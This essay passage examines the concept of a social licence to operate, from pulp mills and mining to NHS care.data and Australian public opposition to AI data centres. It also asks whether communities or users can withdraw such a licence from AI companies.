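A company's response to pressure depends on decisions by the people who run it. For her dissertation, *Testing the Influence of Various “Licenses” in Motivating Corporate Environmental Behavior*, Rorie (2013) gave business people short scenarios and varied the details at random. The scenarios described a manager who either broke an environmental rule, such as by ignoring an EPA order, or went beyond the rules, for example by cutting pollution 40% below the required level. She asked respondents how likely they would be to do the same.

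Each ten-point rise in the perceived chance of damaging the firm's reputation lowered the odds that a respondent would admit any possibility of offending by about 8%. Respondents who expected severe legal penalties for the firm were also less willing to offend. The firm's economic position had little effect. This seems to conflict with the trucking study, but reading about an imaginary company's falling revenue is different from having to pay for a truck.

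The effects of reputation faded once Rorie took account of what respondents expected for themselves. Their views on whether the act was wrong and whether it would help their careers then mattered more. Rorie had predicted that the separate effect of outside pressure would shrink, because in her theory such pressure works by changing what individual managers expect to gain or lose. The result therefore doesn't necessarily count against the licence framework.

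A different result is more awkward for Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton, who had recommended that governments publish firms' emissions. When the company in a scenario had to disclose its toxic releases, respondents were about five percentage points less likely to say they would go beyond the law. Rorie suspects that respondents took the requirement as a sign that the company was being punished.

Rorie also combined the results of studies published up to 2006 on how companies had actually behaved. Social pressure had a small beneficial effect in two of her three calculations and almost none in the third. Legal pressure seemed to have the strongest effect. She described her survey's support for the framework as mixed. Few of the people she contacted replied, most of those who did worked in small organisations, and the survey didn't measure pressure from campaign groups. The survey is better evidence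 of managers' concern for reputation than of what a community can make them do.

### Who issues the licence?

Some critics object to the concept itself. Breakey (2023), in *The Social Licence to Operate*, points out that nobody has settled whose acceptance counts, which might be that of people living nearby or of an international group that cares about the issue. It is also unclear how to decide between families who support a project because they need jobs and neighbours who want to protect the local environment, or what a government should do once a company has plainly lost its licence. According to Stuart, Bond and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptualising social licence to operate*, the word "licence" is also disputed, because it suggests that a single community either grants or refuses permission.

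Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton can avoid part of this difficulty. They were explaining why companies act, so for their purposes the people who count are those who can make a company change. But the outcome may still be unfair. Breakey observes that a community can be badly informed or selfish, and that a noisy or well-connected minority can speak in its name. A company that has obeyed the law also has some claim to know the rules in advance.

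Companies can use this vagueness to their advantage. In *Social licence and mining*, Owen and Kemp (2013) trace the idea's rise to a mining industry that felt under threat. They focus on *Breaking New Ground*, a 2002 report by the International Institute for Environment and Development, which portrayed the industry as distrusted by the public and endangered by opposition groups. They argue that social licence became a way to respond to opponents and keep the industry viable. In their view, it has drawn attention to social issues but offers no shared plan for development and no way to regain the confidence of communities affected by mining.

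Some of the pulp mills fit this criticism. One approach was to offer the community better drinking water in return for tolerating particular emissions, which Gunningham and colleagues describe as "buying off" objections. Residents may have thought this was a good deal, but a company that wants to reduce the risk of protest has little reason to consult people who can't cause trouble.

Free, prior and informed consent requires more than a social licence does, because the people affected must agree before a project goes ahead and have enough information to judge it. A company can claim a social licence after holding one public meeting, and Breakey warns that such claims can help it avoid binding rules or a legal right for communities to decide. He still thinks the idea is worth keeping, because where regulators have grown too close to an industry, saying that it has lost its social licence may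 be one of the few ways to make a government reconsider.

### Measuring acceptance

Some researchers have answered the charge of vagueness by asking residents directly. In *The paths to social licence to operate*, Moffat and Zhang (2014) surveyed people in an Australian mining region over time and used path analysis, a statistical method that estimates direct and indirect influences on an outcome. Trust in the company was crucial to whether people accepted the mine. That trust depended on whether people thought company staff treated them fairly, the quality of their contact with staff, and how much the mine harmed social infrastructure, the services and facilities a community relies on.

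This gives companies something more definite to work on than reputation, and it suggests that good manners alone won't be enough if the mine strains the town. But Moffat and Zhang measure people's opinion of a company, while Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton studied the pressure people can put on it. A survey of residents downstream of the Canadian pulp mill might have shown that most rejected the mill, but they would not have learned from it how to get the riverbank cleaned up.

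## Does AI have a social licence, and who could withdraw it?

People extended the idea of a social licence from industrial sites to data some years before they applied it to AI. Under the care.data scheme, NHS England planned to extract patients' records from family doctors every month for research and for planning health services. The Health and Social Care Act 2012 gave a new national body the power to collect the records, and doctors' contracts obliged them to hand them over unless a patient opted out. But within weeks of the publicity campaign starting, patients and doctors objected so strongly that NHS England suspended the scheme in February 2014. It closed care.data in 2016.

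Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods (2015) argued in *The social licence for research* that NHS England's care.data scheme was lawful but lacked a social licence, an idea they took partly from Gunningham and colleagues' 2004 article on pulp mills. They first blamed the publicity. The leaflet went to 26.5 million households, according to *Liminality and the Limits of Law in Health Research Regulation*, but it looked like junk mail, described the benefits without the risks and had no opt-out form. Patients had also confided in their own doctors and did not expect the details to be shared further. They also had reason to wonder whom the scheme was meant to benefit, since one of its six official aims was economic growth.

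Carter and her co-authors did not survey patients and inferred the lack of a licence largely from the protest, so we can't tell from their article how many people objected. They do explain why the protest surprised officials. In 2006 the Academy of Medical Sciences had claimed strong public support for research on medical records. As Carter and her colleagues point out, most of the evidence for this came from patients who had agreed to take part in a specific study. Their support did not extend to a scheme that would take everyone's records by default.

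### Who says that AI needs a social licence?

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, used a similar phrase at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft* (2026), he warned that "we will quickly lose even the social permission" to spend scarce energy on generating tokens, the small units of text that AI models produce, if the tokens did not improve health, education, public services and business. Nadella's test is whether AI is useful enough to justify the energy. A pulp mill's neighbours applied a different test, since they objected to the smell even though they could hardly doubt that paper was useful.

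*Comfort, trust and benefit* (2026), an Australian working paper, treats a social licence as a requirement for both training and using AI in health care. Participants thought AI's arrival in medicine was inevitable, but they were anxious about having no say in its direction. Their attitude is closer to resignation, which a company could easily mistake for acceptance.

Australian ministers use the term most freely. ABC News' *Labor aims to shape AI revolution* (July 2026) reported Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's warning that the country had a narrow window to set AI's "social licence". Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy, had already said that the government's published expectations of data centre developers "set the social licence for new data centres in Australia", according to the Australian Government's transcript. The law firm Gilbert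 + Tobin agreed in *AI infrastructure expectations* that these expectations effectively codify the social licence.

On Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton's account, a government can't supply a social licence. Neighbours and campaigners set its terms, and if Parliament writes those terms into law, they become part of the legal licence as well. Residents can still object to a data centre that meets all of them. The government's expectations seem to allow for this. According to Conventus Law, the government expects developers to build and maintain a social licence through open engagement with local communities, which would be unnecessary if it had already supplied one.

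### Low trust and high use

Australians are unusually wary of AI. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a study published in 2025. Charlton reported in *Speech to AFR AI Summit* that only 30% of Australians thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, the lowest share of any country surveyed, and that 36% were willing to trust AI.

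In a 2026 survey by Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), only 4% of respondents said they trusted AI companies, according to Digital Watch's *Australian privacy concerns rise as trust in AI companies falls* (2026). The survey sampled 1,504 adults, according to OAIC's *Digital technologies*. Even fewer respondents, 3%, trusted social media companies, which still have many users.

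A third survey covers both opinion and use. Talbot Mills Research questioned 2,010 adults online between 20 and 28 January 2026 for the Safe AI Campaign, and the Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic organisation, published the results. In the campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), 46% said the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, 33% said the reverse and 21% were unsure. Asked to choose between two descriptions of AI developers, 62% chose "pursuing profits at any cost" over one that credited them with working hard on safeguards. The 62% figure warrants some caution because the campaign wants stronger rules and the phrase is loaded.

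In the same survey, 58% said they used AI tools, and about a third of those users thought the risks outweighed the benefits. People who distrust ChatGPT but use it every day put no pressure on OpenAI as users, though their distrust could still lead to laws that constrain the company. Support for strict rules, even if they slowed innovation, rose from 28% in August 2025 to 36% in January 2026, although 53% still preferred what the pollsters called a balanced approach.

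The survey was a poor guide to where the pressure would come from. When people named the biggest risk of AI in their own words, 22% mentioned job losses and only 2% mentioned environmental harm. Yet within months Australians were organising against AI data centres, largely because of the centres' use of electricity and water.

### The government's case for tough rules

Charlton told a business audience in June 2026 that trust produces growth and that companies should invest in it as they do in chips or power. He thought Australians disliked feeling that technology was "being done to them rather than for them", and that the profits went overseas while Australia bore the costs.

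Charlton based his warning on the United States, where legislators in at least eleven states had introduced bills in 2026 to pause or ban new data centres. He said that community opposition had blocked an estimated $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion. He gave no source or period for these figures, but they match the totals that Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, published in 2025, so they probably predate the backlash he was describing. They also measure the value of the projects, not the money lost, since a delayed data centre may still open and a blocked one may move to another county.

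Charlton thought much of the American opposition was justified. The market monitor for PJM, the country's largest electricity market, had found data centres responsible for sharp price rises. Charlton said a typical family there could expect to pay about $70 a month more by 2028.

The Australian expectations were meant to prevent a repeat. They ask developers to bring new renewable power, pay their full share of grid costs, engage with local communities and avoid making water harder to get. They were not law at first, but the Australian Government said it would give priority in its regulatory processes to the proposals that matched them best. A developer who fell short therefore risked a slower approval, but not a fine.

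On 15 July, Albanese announced that standards would become mandatory. Large data centres would be legally required to underwrite their own new power supply and pay their full connection costs, according to the Australian Government's *AI in Australia's interests* (2026). He said they should be "net-generators, not net-users" of electricity, as quoted in Country News' *Water use and Australia’s approach to AI*. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would draft the standards, and Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that legislation should reach Parliament in early 2027. Developers are still lodging applications, which is why several councils and residents' groups want a pause.

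### Lane Cove and the Southern Highlands

Residents took that demand to a Senate inquiry into AI and data centres in September 2026. Much of what follows is their account, as reported in *Developer’s legal threat saw NSW officials bypass consultation on data centre development* in The Point, a news site run by the Australia Institute think tank.

The developer Goodman wants to build a three-storey data centre called Project Mars at Lane Cove West in Sydney. Residents said it would stand 16 metres from the residential boundary and about 160 metres from a primary school, and the inquiry heard that New South Wales had no specific rule against this. Sasha Titchkosky, of Lane Cove Responsible Planning, said Goodman had told locals that consultation wasn't really going to change its plans and had refused to meet them in person. Another member of the group, Paul Trainor, asked why officials assessed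 data centres one at a time when their emissions, light and heat add up.

The dispute in the Southern Highlands, a rural area south-west of Sydney, is also about a power station. The company Cloud Carrier wants to build a 673-megawatt gas-fired plant near the town of Moss Vale, solely to run up to three private data centres. Jessica Ryall, a local campaigner, quoted an email in which a state planner said officials had issued the project's assessment requirements quickly and without consultation because the developer had threatened legal action. She said the state had since repealed the requirement to consult.

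About 400 people attended a forum against the plant in August (Carless, *Big turnout for Stop the Gas Plant forum*, 2026). The organisers' plan is much like the ones that worked against pulp mills. They hope to make the project "too risky to proceed", press the state government to refuse it, and influence the new federal standards (The Southern Wire, *Community must present a collective voice on gas plant proposal*, 2026). Planning law gives them another way to influence the outcome, because the level of public interest partly determines whether the state planning minister or an independent commission decides (Wingecarribee Shire Council, *Southern Highlands Data Campus Power Station Proposal*).

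Cloud Carrier's plan also shows that telling data centres to supply their own power can protect household electricity bills across the country but leave one town with a power station. The proposed gas plant would spare the public grid, but it would not meet the federal call for renewable energy, and it has become the main local grievance.

Some residents have tried to work out what they would accept. Carless (2026), in *Is there such thing as a 'good' data centre?*, describes a "community counter offer" organised by four groups, including the consultancy BWD Strategic. The groups planned online polling, deliberative sessions and quadratic voting, in which each additional vote for the same option uses more of a voter's credits, so that people can show how strongly they feel. Gaye White, who spoke for one of the groups at the launch, told the Senate inquiry two weeks later that the government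 had to stop "anything like this". These positions are compatible because a person can reject one project and still name terms for a better one.

In November Heilbuth (2026), a member of BWD Strategic, announced the workshop's outcome in *An Australian first*, presenting it as the Southern Highlands community setting new terms for data centres. A week later the same website published a letter of protest, Skirka's (2026) *A curated workshop does not speak for the Southern Highlands*. Breakey's question about whose acceptance counts had become a practical one, because a developer who met the workshop's terms could claim a social licence that the people who had filled the August forum did not have to recognise.

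### Do stricter rules deter investors?

The clearest sign that opposition can hurt a company came from Melbourne. In October 2026 Jemena, which runs part of the electricity network, paused work on power lines for the M3 data centre because of community opposition. Shares in the centre's owner, NextDC, then fell by more than 40%, according to The Queenslander's *Don't scare off data centre investment* (2026). The residents had no hold over NextDC's customers, but their opposition interrupted the work of a supplier it couldn't do without, and investors reacted. Jemena had only paused the work, so the fall reflects what investors feared as much as anything residents had yet achieved.

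The Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies, sees regulation as the greater danger. In a submission to the prime minister's department that month, it said developers already engage communities "early enough to inform planning" and keep them informed about noise, water and energy. It wanted nationally consistent rules and a single entry point for approvals, with states and councils still doing the assessments. It warned that investment would otherwise go abroad.

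Residents gave the Senate inquiry a different account. One volunteer, who lived less than a kilometre from a data centre at Marsden Park, said she first heard of it in June 2026, although it had won approval in 2025. We can't learn what developers usually do from an industry submission or a panel of opponents. But a few badly handled projects may unsettle investors in the rest, and then good average conduct would give developers little protection.

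By contrast, Macdonald, a policy director at the Centre for Future Work, argues in *Government light touch regulation* that the government has regulated too little to earn the trust that Charlton wants. In late 2025 the government dropped a plan for mandatory guardrails on high-risk uses of AI. Its new AI Safety Institute can test models and give advice, but it isn't a regulator. She notes that 56% of Australians in the Melbourne and KPMG survey disagreed that current regulation was adequate, compared with 38% across all the countries surveyed.

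That survey came out before the government dropped the guardrails, so the decision can't explain the low trust in the survey. It is also hard to tell from a single survey whether new rules would raise trust. Macdonald's article appears to predate the July announcement, which addresses part of her complaint. But her main concern is AI at work, and rules about power and water will do little for an employee whose manager has handed decisions to software.

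The NextDC episode supports Charlton's claim that public opposition frightens investors, but gives less support to his remedy. The objection in Melbourne was to power lines, and neighbours may still not want a line even if the developer has paid for all of it.

### Which conditions do data centres meet?

Gunningham and his colleagues studied pollution, so it is an inference that their conditions for a binding social licence also apply to AI. Data centres meet most of these conditions. Each has an address, a named developer and neighbours who can see and hear it. Those neighbours can organise through existing local groups, and officials have started to listen to them. A data centre also needs planning approval and a grid connection, and opponents can delay either.

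The idea of a social licence fits less well when many data centres cause a harm together. No household can trace a higher electricity bill to one data centre, and assessing each one separately makes the total harm harder to see. Developers such as Cloud Carrier also have no consumer brand, so there is little for consumers to boycott.

Unlike a mine, a data centre isn't tied to one place, so its developer can often try another town or country. Australians could keep using a model that runs on computers overseas. A town that drives away a data centre therefore withdraws the social licence only for that building, and the AI company that planned to rent space there may lose some time and money but keep all its users.

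### What about the models themselves?

An AI model that people use over the internet has no neighbours. Some of its harms are also hard to notice. In the January 2026 survey, 59% of Australians said they had recently seen an image or video and could not tell whether it was real. Even someone who recognises a fake usually can't tell which company's model made it. A graduate who doesn't get an interview can't know whether AI was the reason, or which company's AI it was. These people live far apart and may never learn that they share a grievance, so they have difficulty agreeing on a demand.

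Some harms are easier to trace. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, there is a record of the conversation under the company's name, and an artist may recognise her own work in a model's output. People are more likely to put pressure on AI companies over cases like these than over a general loss of jobs or of trust in what they see online, even if those losses turn out to be larger.

AI companies have reputations to lose, unlike the trucking firms that Thornton and colleagues studied. In the Safe AI Campaign survey, 73% of AI users said they regularly used ChatGPT, so most would at least recognise the name if a campaign targeted it. They could also switch to a competitor in minutes. But switching punishes one company and rewards another, which improves conduct only if customers can tell which company behaves better.

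Organisations that buy AI are in a stronger position than individual users, because a hospital or government department knows its supplier, can ask how the model handles data, and can cancel the contract. The patients in care.data were as scattered as AI's users are now, and found it just as hard to see what might happen to their records. They succeeded partly because the scheme had one name and one body in charge, and because their doctors, whose cooperation it needed, also objected. Nurses or teachers who refused to work with a particular AI tool could put similar pressure on their employers, who could then press the supplier, much as the Los Angeles ports did with the trucking firms.
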